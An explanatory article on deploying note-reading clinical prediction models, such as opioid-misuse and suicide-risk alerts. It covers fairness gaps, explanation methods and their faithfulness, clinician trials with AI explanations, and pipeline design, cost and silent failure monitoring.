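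A harder decision is what to do about patients for whom the model works badly. PRIME had an AUC of 0.81 in its final test, compared with 0.61 for the aggression checklist the hospital was using, although the checklist covers fewer kinds of event. But at the chosen threshold, PRIME caught only 30% of adverse events overall, 16% among Black patients and 16% among First Nations patients. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of such patients in the data. The test included 73 Black and 19 First Nations patients, so the estimates for these groups are imprecise.

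Switching the tool off for these groups would deprive them of any benefit. Lowering the threshold for them would cause more false alarms, which on a psychiatric ward could mean more unwanted restrictions. Getting better data before launch is probably the safest course. If a ward uses the tool anyway, staff should keep up their usual checks on patients without an alert, because PRIME missed seven in ten events even across all patients.

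### What did Wisconsin's clinicians change?

Before launch, the Wisconsin team interviewed five potential users: three nurse practitioners, a family medicine trainee and a surgeon. Afshar and colleagues report that the team then added more detail to the alert, gave clinicians a way to refuse the recommendation, excluded certain patients, changed when and where the alert would appear, and produced an educational flyer. They do not say which patients were excluded, so another hospital would find that decision hard to copy.

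The team then ran two short improvement cycles between December 2022 and February 2023. In each, it made a change, observed the effect and decided what to do next.

In the first cycle, the team added emergency department notes to the model's input so that the alert would appear sooner. For the man with the infected arm, the input would then include his sister's remark at triage and the doctor's "?early withdrawal" hours before the admission note. The change probably helped, but it also altered how the model worked. The developers had tested SMART-AI on a single document containing all of a patient's notes from the first 24 hours. In live use, the software recalculates the score after each new note, so a patient has many chances to cross the threshold, often based on very little text. The accuracy figures from Rush do not directly apply to this repeated scoring.

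In the second cycle, the developers changed the alert because the addiction team wanted to know why a ward was asking for a consultation. The alert now also preselected an order for the Clinical Opiate Withdrawal Scale, on which staff rate signs such as sweating, yawning and restlessness, so that the consultant would have a withdrawal score. Over four weeks, clinicians ordered the scale and the consultation together significantly more often. Preselecting an order easily changes what people do, so this result shows that the design worked, but not that patients were better off.

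Afshar and colleagues then surveyed clinicians who had used the alert. All six respondents called it helpful and said it did not disrupt their work. Six people are too few to represent a hospital, and those who liked the alert may have been more willing to answer. After the hospital-wide launch, clinicians dismissed about nine in ten alerts. A larger pilot that counted dismissals would have better tested whether clinicians found the alert acceptable.

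### What do patients want?

Wisconsin's published interviews and surveys included only staff. An opioid alert can affect how staff treat a patient, so patients have good reason to want a say in its design. Some mental health researchers now involve patients from the start, an approach called co-design.

The CARES advisory group includes people with lived experience, family carers, suicide prevention associations and emergency clinicians. At its first meeting, in December 2024, members disagreed about whether patients should see their own risk. Some thought seeing it would help patients take part in their care, while others feared that people would take the result as final or unchangeable. López-Fernández and colleagues report the group's views together, so it is unclear whether patients and clinicians held different views.

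The participants also wanted the score to reflect changes in a person's condition, because people who often visit emergency departments could otherwise trigger the same alert every time. They worried that the system would overlook people who are homeless or have few medical records. They asked for separate procedures for patients in police custody, and for staff to record whether somebody had come with the patient, since a companion can help with the plan after an alert. They also wanted clear information about consent, data sharing and how well the model performs.

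The prototype works separately from the hospital's record system, so a clinician would have to type in the patient's data, probably during triage. The participants doubted that emergency staff would have time, and suggested primary care or telephone emergency services as easier places to collect the information.

Other projects have sought patients' views. Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, studied how young patients, their caregivers and clinicians view the use of machine learning to classify suicide risk. Kan, Jörg and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Cocreated Decision Aid for Patients With Depression*, combined data-driven prediction with the needs of patients and clinicians. A decision aid is meant for patients and clinicians to use together, so its designers have to make a prediction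 understandable to both. An alert that only staff can see doesn't have to be understandable to patients, but the clinician then has to decide what to tell the patient about why the addiction team has come.

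## What can a clinician learn from a score drawn from the notes?

Clinicians can explain an alert to a patient only if they know what set it off. Suppose the emergency doctor who wrote "?early withdrawal" about the man with the infected arm opens the man's chart the next day and finds an opioid alert with a score of 0.31. Most of that score may come from the doctor's own tentative note or from the sister's remark to the triage nurse, but the doctor can't tell which from the number alone.

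A clinician can learn little from the size of the score. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) tested a forerunner of SMART-AI on 56,227 hospital stays at Rush. A reviewer then read the charts of the 1,091 stays in which the classifier and the screening questionnaire disagreed. The average score was 0.96 where the reviewer found definite opioid misuse and 0.81 where the reviewer found none. These scores had not yet been recalibrated, but either would probably alarm a doctor.

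Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 studies, mostly based on interviews, of clinicians' experiences with these systems. In several studies, clinicians struggled to interpret percentages for individual patients. One hospital replaced its delirium percentages with three risk levels shortly after launch. Clinicians in 13 of the studies wanted to see which variables had influenced a score, and they cared most about variables they could change. The review excluded tools that read text. For those tools, the closest thing to a variable is a phrase in a note, and there are several ways to identify the phrases that influenced a score.

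### Highlighted words and integrated gradients

An attribution method gives each word or medical concept a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction, and software can colour the text to match. The simplest such number is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. But the gradient only describes how the model behaves on inputs very close to the finished note. If the model is already almost certain, a slight change in any input may barely move the score, so even the decisive word can appear unimportant.

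Integrated gradients get around this by starting from a neutral input, called the baseline, and moving to the real note in small steps. The contribution of input *i* is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model, x is the real input, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real note). The integral is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the real note. The contributions add up to the difference between the real note's score and the baseline's score.

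Suppose a hypothetical model looks for two concepts in a note, "heroin" and "overdose". A note with neither scores 0.07. "Heroin" adds 0.40, and "overdose" adds another 0.20 only if "heroin" is also present, so a note with both scores 0.67.

- On the way from baseline to note, the gradient for "heroin" rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so its average is 0.50.
- The gradient for "overdose" rises from 0 to 0.20, so its average is 0.10.

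The two contributions add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.07 and 0.67. Gradients taken only at the finished note would have been 0.60 and 0.20, which add up to more than the whole score. Software approximates the average with a limited number of steps. With two steps, at the halfway point and the end, the total here would be 0.70, and with 50 steps it would be 0.604.

The Wisconsin team used this method to inspect SMART-AI. Joyce, Markossian and colleagues (2022) report in *The Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support Tool Using Natural Language Processing* that each concept enters the network as a list of 300 numbers. The software therefore has to combine 300 contributions into one per concept. Afshar and colleagues illustrate the result with the triage note that lists an old heroin overdose, using warm colours for concepts that raised the score and cool colours for those that lowered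 it.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and the paper is unclear about it. The paper describes the baseline once as padding, the blank filler that brings inputs to equal length, and once as a generic note with random concepts. The baseline scored 0.0693 and the real note 0.6753, so the colours account for a difference of about 0.61. But the alert threshold is 0.05. Unless 0.0693 is a score from before recalibration, the baseline, which is meant to be neutral, would itself have set off the alert, and the colours would show why this patient scored far above the baseline but not why he crossed the threshold.

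The analytics team examined these attributions afterwards to monitor the model. Afshar and colleagues do not describe them as part of the alert.

### Concepts, topics and written reasons

SMART-AI's explanations consist of medical concepts because the network receives coded concepts instead of the words in the notes. "Heroin use", "heroin misuse" and "heroin abuse" all share one code. This has an advantage, since a writer's choice of a harsher word does not raise the patient's score. But a list that shows only "heroin" leaves out who used it, when, and who wrote it down. To be useful at the bedside, the list should link each concept to its original sentence.

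A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same notes, then describes each note as a mixture of these groups. Mosteiro and colleagues built one from 835,000 psychiatric notes in Utrecht. They chose 25 topics because that number gave the highest coherence, a measure of how well the main words in each topic belong together. They represented each admission as 25 topic weights, which a classifier combined with facts such as age and diagnosis to predict violence. The predictions were about as accurate as those from their less readable methods.

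The researchers hoped that topics would help explain the classifier's decisions, but age and note length most often ranked as important, and a nurse can do nothing about either. Topics also lose the events behind the words. Mosteiro and colleagues suggest that an earlier Utrecht model linked the word "door" to violence because many notes describe patients hitting objects. A nurse who sees "door" in a list of words would be unlikely to guess this, but would immediately understand "kicked the door when refused a cigarette".

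Reasons written by a language model are the easiest to read. For the man with the infected arm, a model might write that his sister reports an empty bottle by week two and that a doctor suspected withdrawal. But this explanation is also model output, so it may include facts that had no effect on the score, omit facts that did, or add details that are not in the notes. If a hospital asks a separate language model to explain a score from SMART-AI, the explanation is only a guess, because that model has no access to the network's calculation.

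In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI errors that sound confident. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake is usually noticeable, for instance because the doctor sounds unsure. The surgeon added that junior doctors may not feel able to question AI output that sounds confident.

### Does the explanation match the calculation?

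An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a clinician, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. It can be one without the other. For example, a model might flag a patient because the note is long, while the explanation highlights the word "oxycodone".

Afshar and colleagues used LIME to check SMART-AI. LIME makes many copies of a patient's input with some of the concepts removed, scores each copy with the network, and fits a simple linear model to the scores. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation. Averaged over 2,000 hospital stays, the top concepts were ethanol for alcohol misuse, heroin for opioid misuse and cocaine for misuse of other drugs. The team rightly calls this face validity, or plausibility.

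They also report how closely the linear models reproduced the network's scores, which is better evidence of faithfulness. The median R² was 0.95 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. But the 2,000 stays were a random sample of the training data, in which only 3.5% of patients had any misuse. About 70 of the stays would have been true cases, so a median over the whole sample reveals little about how well the linear models fit the patients whom the tool flags.

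A deletion test is more direct. Suppose our patient's score is 0.31 and the explanation highlights "oxycodone" and "withdrawal". The team removes those two concepts and runs the model again. It then restores them, removes two other concepts at random, and reruns the model, repeating this random deletion perhaps 50 times. If the score drops to 0.06 without the highlighted concepts but stays near 0.30 without the random ones, the explanation is probably faithful. If it stays near 0.30 either way, the highlighted concepts seem plausible but did not produce the score. The team should repeat the test on a few hundred flagged patients, since one success could be luck.

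The test has two weaknesses. If three notes mention withdrawal, removing one mention may not change the score even though withdrawal affects it, so the team has to remove every mention. A note with text deleted is also unlike anything in the training data, and the score may change because of the gaps.

A better way to test reasons written by a language model is to edit the facts in the notes. The team changes "the bottle is empty by week two" to "the bottle lasts the month", runs the model again, and checks whether the score falls. It should also change a fact the model did not mention, such as that the man sleeps in his car. If the score changes, the written reason left out something that affected it. Software can separately check that every quotation in the reason appears in the record. This catches invented facts, but a genuine quotation may still have had no influence on the score.

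### Denials, relatives and old problems

A faithful explanation can reveal that the model misread the note. A model can misread text in ways that it cannot misread a laboratory value, because a word such as "heroin" also appears in the notes of people who have never used it. The table shows the input SMART-AI's network would probably receive from five phrases, given its dictionary and settings.

| Phrase in the note | Probable input to the network | What a reader understands |
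|---|---|---|
| "Heroin use" | Heroin use | Current use |
| "Denies heroin use" | Heroin use | No reported use |
| "History of heroin use" | A separate code for past use | Past use, date unknown |
| "Family history of substance misuse" | A separate code for family history | A relative's problem |
| "Brother injects heroin" | Heroin, with nothing to show whose | A relative's problem |

The dictionary handles a relative's history well if the writer uses the standard phrase, and probably badly otherwise. Denials of use look like current use because Wisconsin did not turn on the negation module, which marks a concept as absent after words like "denies" or "no". Afshar and colleagues say only that they did not use the module and that other projects can turn it on.

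Leaving negation detection off is defensible. A network can learn from the surrounding concepts which mentions of heroin matter, and the results from Rush suggest that this one did. Notes on hospital patients often record that they deny using drugs, but the model flagged only 1% of patients without opioid misuse, so such a denial is very unlikely to be enough for a flag. Negation software also makes errors, for example by applying "denies" to the oxycodone as well as the heroin in "denies heroin, takes sister's oxycodone". And a denial can carry information, because somebody had a reason to ask.

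The module's setting has to be the same in training and in use. If Wisconsin turned the module on now, the network would receive a kind of input it was not trained on.

The case is weaker in a hospital whose templates print a denial in every note, and for the first score of a stay, which may come from a short triage note where "denies heroin use" is the only mention of drugs. A hospital can check this before launch by finding patients whose notes mention opioids only in a denial and counting how many the model flags. If it flags more than a handful, it needs retraining with negation handling switched on.

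Old problems are harder to judge, because it isn't always clear that the model has made a mistake. The triage note from Wisconsin gave a date for the heroin overdose, but a date is not a medical concept, so the network probably received the overdose without its date. An overdose last month would then count the same as one fifteen years ago.

In nearly all of the 1,091 disagreements in the Rush chart review, the classifier had flagged a patient whose questionnaire was negative. The reviewer judged opioid misuse at least probable in 533 of them. For 345 of those, about two-thirds, the reason was evidence of earlier misuse in the record. Afshar and colleagues take the 533 as a sign that patients under-report drug use to screeners. That is plausible for the 99 cases the reviewer called definite, because the patient had to have admitted misuse to staff or a clinician had to have recorded current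 misuse. But most of the 533 were only "probable", and a documented history of misuse alone was enough for that label, even if the patient was in remission. Someone who stopped using heroin ten years ago could answer the questionnaire truthfully and still count as a case it had missed.

Whether a patient with a past addiction should trigger an alert depends on what the alert is for. A doctor about to prescribe opioids after surgery would want to know about the addiction, but an unannounced visit from the addiction team might only embarrass the patient. Afshar and colleagues also warn that a wrong label can be highly stigmatising.

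When clinicians copy text from earlier notes, one old line can turn up in several recent notes by different authors, and a clinician who sees it highlighted four times may take it for four separate observations. The alert should show who first wrote the statement and when. Software can find both by searching earlier notes for the same passage.

In most of the clear mistakes, the classifier seems to have confused one kind of substance use with another. The reviewer found no opioid misuse in 558 of the disagreements, but 373 of those patients misused something else, most often alcohol, cocaine or cannabis. Only two of the 558 had an earlier mention of opioid misuse, so old mentions do not account for these mistakes. An explanation could help here, because a doctor who sees an opioid alert with "cocaine" highlighted has good reason to doubt it.

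### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

The best-known experiment suggests that explanations of AI predictions help clinicians little. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction.

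| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the bias (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), but most of the harm remained. The trial therefore cannot exclude a useful effect, but it gives no good reason to rely on one.

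Later work on images has been no more encouraging, and it suggests that clinicians can like an explanation without it clearly improving their accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In a survey of 97 clinicians in the same review, heatmaps got high marks for being understandable and trustworthy.

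Explanations in words might work better, since a clinician can dispute a stated reason. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a description of about 55 words and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

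Radiologists who got the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those without AI by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice support only part of this:

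| Format | GPT-4 was correct | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who read the reasoning rejected wrong advice far more often than those with the ranked list, but no more often than those who got a plain diagnosis. Their advantage over the plain-diagnosis group seems to have come from getting better advice and being more willing to follow it when it was right. The reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, but it no longer had a significant effect when they kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong.

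The figures for wrong advice also rest on very few cases (four for the step-by-step format, five for the plain diagnosis and seven for the ranked list), and the cases were not all the same across formats. But the trial does show the danger of the ranked list fairly clearly. A list of five looks complete, and Spitzer and colleagues think it may discourage doctors from considering anything else. A hospital that wants a language model to comment on its alerts should be wary of that format.

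None of these experiments tested a risk score computed from a patient's notes. The trial with radiologists comes closest because its explanations were written, but its cases still depended on scans. Its participants also had to name a disease, while a clinician who gets an opioid alert only has to decide whether to ask for a consultation. The evidence therefore applies only loosely to text-based alerts.

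A hospital could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply by adapting a design from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. For 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each factor had the wrong contribution, and showed them to doctors without saying so. If doctors are as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. For an opioid alert, researchers could highlight random sentences for some patients and the sentences that most influenced the score for others. They should also include sentences flagged in error, such as a patient's denial of drug use or a mention of a brother's heroin use, and count how often clinicians notice the mistake.

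### Explanation or proven accuracy?

Some people hold that clinicians should not act on a score whose basis they cannot examine. Clinicians remain responsible for the patient, and they cannot tell from a model's accuracy across thousands of patients whether today's flag came from misreading a note that the patient denies a symptom. The US Food and Drug Administration has some sympathy with this view and has called for software whose reasoning clinicians can review. Clinicians may also ignore advice that comes without an explanation. In one study that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians liked the purpose of a tool that recommended doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, but they seldom followed its recommendations because it gave no reasons for them.

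Others answer that explanations give clinicians false reassurance, and that trust in a tool should depend on testing. Medicine has long relied on trials to justify using drugs whose mechanism nobody understood. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives clinicians seven questions to ask before they trust an AI tool. They cover the decision the tool changes, the patients in the studies, the definition of the outcome, the comparison, the performance, the consequences of errors and who is accountable. None is about why a particular patient got a particular score.

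The disagreement is largely about whether clinicians can use an explanation to catch a model's mistake. Experiments so far mostly suggest that they can't, which favours putting accuracy first. A hospital with a limited budget should fund a larger silent trial, in which the model runs without clinicians seeing its scores, before it funds coloured highlighting to explain those scores.

But highlighting is easier to check in notes than in X-rays. A doctor has no easy way to tell whether a patch of colour over a rib makes sense, but can dismiss an opioid alert in seconds after seeing "brother injects heroin" under it. Showing the sentence with its author and original date is easy and would probably prevent some false referrals, even if the highlighting is imperfect.

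Even a perfect explanation would not help the patients a model misses. Their doctors get no alert, so they have no sentence from the notes to check. Only testing the model can show how many such patients there are.

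## How does a note become an alert at the bedside?

A patient can also go without an alert because the right notes never reached the model. At Wisconsin, several programs process each note after a doctor files it and before an alert appears. The emergency doctor's note on the man with the infected arm illustrates how these programs work together. The doctor saw him at 16:00 on Monday and filed the note, which included "?early withdrawal", at 18:40.

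### One note's route

When the doctor files the note in Wisconsin's Epic record system, Cloverleaf, a program that passes data between hospital systems, sends out a copy as an HL7 version 2 message. HL7 (Health Level 7) is a family of standards for exchanging health data, and version 2 is an older one whose messages are lines of text with vertical bars between the fields. The message holds the note, a number for the hospital stay and a few facts such as the patient's date of birth. A small program on a rented computer in Microsoft's Azure cloud receives it and sends back an acknowledgement.

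The program then checks whether the note qualifies. The supplement to the team's later paper, *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*, gives the rules in pseudocode (an outline of the software in near-plain English). The patient must be at least 18, the location must be listed as "University Hospital", and less than 24 hours must have passed since admission. The man meets all three conditions, so the program saves his note in a folder.

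The 24-hour rule depends on which start time is used, and SMART-AI was trained on notes filed within 24 hours of arrival, not admission. The ward doctor's note, "likely opioid use disorder, call addiction team", enters the record at 16:20 on Tuesday, more than 26 hours after the man arrived, so it is too late to count. But if the system counts from an admission time of 19:00 on Monday, only about 21 hours have passed and the note counts. A hospital that copies the design should check whether its messages contain the arrival time or the admission time.

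Every 15 minutes (5 in the pseudocode), a script in Databricks, a cloud platform for storing and analysing data, collects the text waiting to be processed. The language tool cTAKES turns the text into concept codes, and the network computes a new probability from all the notes so far. The script saves this probability, for example 0.31, in a table next to the stay's ID number.

No alert appears until a clinician opens the man's chart. Epic's software then contacts Nebula, the company's cloud service for prediction models. Nebula sends the number of the hospital stay to Databricks and gets back the saved score, 0.31. The alert appears because the score is above the threshold of 0.05.

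*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023), which describes a similar system at Stanford, distinguishes time-based triggers, which run a model at set intervals, from event-based ones, which run it when a clinician does something such as signing an order. The Wisconsin system computes scores at set intervals and displays them in response to an event. The clinician never has to wait for cTAKES, but the score can be 15 minutes behind the record. That delay hardly matters for an opioid consultation. The doctor took two hours and 40 minutes to file the man's note, far longer than it could have taken for the next batch to run.

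### Speed, security and cost

The Wisconsin team aimed to process 1,000 notes a minute, far more than the screener needs. Patients at Rush had about 12 notes each in the development data. At that rate, Wisconsin's 500 or so weekly stays would produce fewer than 900 notes a day. The spare capacity would help to clear a backlog after a fault or to run other models on the same feed.

The team also aimed for 99.9% availability, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. Even a single nine-hour outage would do little harm here, since most patients stay for days and the alert would appear the next time somebody opened the chart. That delay would be too long for a sepsis alert. A third target limited the error rate, but Afshar and colleagues give no figure for it.

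Cybersecurity approval caused the longest delay, mainly because protected patient information had to pass between Microsoft's cloud and Epic's. The team then needed another six months to set up acceptable security monitoring and checks. Nebula now has to send a digital token, and Databricks accepts requests only from an approved range of internet addresses. A hospital planning something similar should probably start the security review before it writes any software.

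The build took 28 months, from October 2020 to January 2023, and cost $355,700. Afshar and colleagues attribute $234,300 of this to staff, $109,800 to storage and computing equipment, and $11,600 to training clinicians. The staff time comes to only about 18 months of full-time work for one person, so much of the 28 months was probably waiting time. The total appears to leave out the time of security reviewers and committees and the cost of developing the model at Rush.

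Running the screener cost another $106,100 in its first eight months, of which $101,400 paid for the equivalent of one full-time machine learning engineer and only $2,800 for storage and computing. At this rate, running costs would overtake the cost of the build in a little over two years, so the team's expectation before launch that start-up costs would be the greater burden for small hospitals now looks doubtful. Several small hospitals could perhaps share an engineer, and a second model on the same pipeline should cost much less than the first.

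### What can fail without anyone noticing?

A system can meet its availability target and still return wrong scores. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of language-model systems, found that 53% of the public incidents it could verify were silent. It notes that the usual software checks measure whether and how fast a response came, but not whether it was right. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of practitioners outside medicine, found that faulty data emerged as the main type of failure in six of seven sessions.

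Hospital alerts had this problem long before they used neural networks. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated several malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including one that followed a change in the code for a laboratory test. Of the 29 chief medical information officers they surveyed, 27 had seen malfunctions in their own systems. Staff soon complain about an alert that fires too often, but *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* warns that one firing too rarely can go undetected for long periods.

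#### The feed stops

If Cloverleaf stops sending notes, Databricks still answers every request. Patients who already have a score keep it, so their alerts continue, but new patients never get a score. The number of alerts would fall only gradually, as the flagged patients went home.

Wisconsin planned a weekly dashboard with a control chart, which plots the alert rate against the limits of its normal variation. This would be slow to reveal a stopped feed, because the alert fired in only four or five stays a week, so several days without a new one would look normal. Counting incoming notes is much faster. Hundreds arrive each day, so a daytime gap of an hour or two should set off an alarm for the engineers.

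#### Somebody renames a field

The program accepts a note only if its location reads exactly "University Hospital". If an administrator changed the name to "University Hospital Madison", the program would reject every note without reporting an error. SMART-AI reads notes of any type, so renaming a note type should not affect it. But a model that reads only discharge notes, as NYUTron does, would receive no notes if its feed selected them by name and that name changed.

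To catch changes in the incoming notes, the software should log each note it rejects, with the reason, and count accepted notes by type and location every day. A person should check whenever a new type or location name appears or a familiar one disappears. Larger changes call for a new silent run. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an intensive-care model in Bern that recalculates patients' risks every five minutes. After the hospital moved to a new data system in 2024, the team had to revise the mapping between the hospital's data and the model's inputs, and then ran the model silently before a trial.

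#### The score covers only half the notes

A single note can be lost, for example if cTAKES fails on that file, and the model then calculates the score from the remaining notes.

The published pseudocode could lead to two such errors. It saves each note in a file named after the stay, without specifying whether a second note is added to the first or overwrites it. It also adds a new row to the table for each score, but the request from Epic does not specify the latest row. The working system presumably handles both, since Afshar and colleagues report that each score uses all the notes available at the time. A hospital that followed the pseudocode literally might score one note at a time or show an old score.

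To check that a score used all of a patient's notes, the software should save the IDs of the notes it used and compare them with the list in the patient's record. If any are missing, it should rescore the patient and tell the engineers. It shouldn't treat a low score from an incomplete set of notes as a negative result.

#### The alert reaches the wrong team

Even if the pipeline works perfectly, the patient's own team may never see the alert. Wisconsin's clinicians gave a reason for 355 of their dismissals, and in 38 of these they said they were not on the patient's main team. The true number is probably much higher, because they dismissed most alerts without giving a reason.

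For each flagged patient, the hospital can list who saw the alert and compare their teams with the team responsible for the patient that day. It can then calculate the share of flagged patients whose own team never saw the alert. If that share is high, the alert should appear only to the responsible team, provided the record keeps team assignments up to date.

Staff can also test most of the route by creating a fictitious patient in the live system. Every day, and after every update to the record system, software should file a note with a known score for this patient, open the chart and confirm that the alert appears. This test wouldn't reveal that one real patient's note had gone missing, so the hospital still needs the comparison with the record's list.

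### Four ways to deliver a score

The hospital can deliver the score in several ways. Corbin and colleagues describe pop-up alerts, columns in patient lists, rows on the charts where nurses record vital signs, and messages to a clinician's inbox. A nurse can also read the scores and phone the ward.

| Form | Who receives it | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting alert | Whoever opens the chart | A decision somebody must make now | Also interrupts people who cannot act |
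| Passive flag | Anyone who looks at that part of the screen | Useful background information | Easy to overlook |
| Ranked list | A specialist team | A team that can see only a few patients a day | Nobody sees a new name until the next check |
| Nurse's call | The patient's own doctor or nurse | Rare, urgent events | Needs staff around the clock |

#### Vanderbilt's trial

After the silent trial of its suicide-risk model, Vanderbilt compared the first two forms in a randomised trial. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*. It ran for six months in neurology clinics that did not ask every patient about suicide. The model reads coded data, not notes, but the trial tested how to display a score, so its main finding probably applies to models that read notes too.

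When each patient checked in, the software predicted the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The predicted risk was at least 2% in 596 of 7,732 visits, and the record system randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two displays. The interrupting display opened a window suggesting an assessment. The passive display showed the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a side panel and opened the same window only if the clinician moved the pointer over them.

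| | Interrupting alert | Passive flag |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The interrupting alert prompted more assessments, but the true difference may be smaller than the one measured, because a decision to assess counted only if the clinician recorded it in the alert window. If a neurologist noticed the flag and asked the patient about suicide without recording that decision, it would not have been counted.

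A comparison with the previous year supports this suspicion. With no alert, clinicians documented an assessment in their notes for 64 of 832 similar visits (8%), twice the rate with the passive flag. A flag alone is unlikely to discourage assessments. The difference may arise because the trial seems to have counted only assessments that followed a choice in the window, while the search of the previous year's notes counted any assessment. Alternatively, clinicians who saw pop-ups for some patients may have come to treat the lack of one as reassurance.

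The notes contained no record of nearly half of the clinicians' decisions to assess after an interrupting alert (58 of 121), so some of those assessments may not have happened.

The trial was too small to show whether either display prevents suicide attempts. The researchers found no attempts in the 30 days after the visits, although the average predicted risk of about 3.3% implies about 19 among the 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the predicted risks were almost certainly much too high for these clinics.

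#### What this means for an opioid alert

Wisconsin could not expect clinicians to respond to 42% of its alerts. At Vanderbilt, a clinician saw the alert window at the start of a visit, when the patient was already there or about to come in. Wisconsin's alert appeared 4,328 times in eight months, a median of 10 times per flagged stay, often to people who had opened the chart for another reason.

A ranked list for the addiction team looks like a better starting point for this tool. It would have had four or five new names a week. An addiction counsellor could have read each chart and phoned the ward about the patients who seemed to need a visit, which would have taken perhaps an hour or two a week. However, ward doctors might not welcome unrequested suggestions from a specialist. The Vanderbilt trial tested neither lists nor calls, so a hospital would have to do its own comparison of them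 with an alert.

### Should a hospital build its own pipeline?

Record vendors such as Epic offer an easier route, with ready-made models and a platform on which hospitals can run some of their own. Corbin and colleagues say such platforms reduce the technical work and make models easier to share between hospitals, but found them hard to use for custom models trained on a hospital's own research data. Afshar and colleagues built part of their pipeline outside the record system because many vendors could not run custom language-processing models. Both accounts date from 2023, so a hospital should ask its vendor what the platform supports now.

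Wisconsin's system is a hybrid in which the hospital runs the model and Epic displays the alert. This lets the hospital choose the model, keep the exact text behind each score and run a new version without displaying its alerts. Stanford's system can also randomly choose which patients' scores to display, which makes a trial easier. Vanderbilt randomised inside Epic's record system, so randomisation does not always require a separate pipeline.

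The hospital has to make the live data match the data used in training. Stanford's models were trained on a research database several processing steps removed from the live record. When Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models silently to predict abnormal laboratory results, all 12 had a lower AUC than in retrospective tests, by between 0.01 and 0.08. They suggest drift, leakage and imperfect matching between the two sources as possible causes. The models used coded data, and notes create even more opportunities for mismatches.

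A hospital should usually choose the vendor's tool if it addresses the right clinical question and the vendor lets the hospital access the raw scores and their inputs for testing. Building its own tool makes sense when the useful information is in the notes, no vendor model reads them well, and the hospital can keep paying an engineer after the grant ends.

#### What FHIR and CDS Hooks change

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a newer HL7 standard, reduces the custom work in a pipeline. It lets a program request specific data, such as one patient's notes or laboratory results, over the web in a predictable format. US law now requires support for it. Wisconsin's HL7 version 2 feed sends each note only once, and the pipeline has to capture it then. With FHIR, the program could request the full list of a patient's notes just before scoring, which would reveal any it had missed.

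CDS Hooks is a standard for showing an outside service's output on the clinician's screen. At a defined moment, such as when a clinician opens a chart, the record system calls the service, which returns a short "card" of information or suggestions. This could replace the custom link between Epic, Nebula and Databricks. The hospital would still need to compute scores in advance, because a clinician will not wait while software processes a whole stay's notes.

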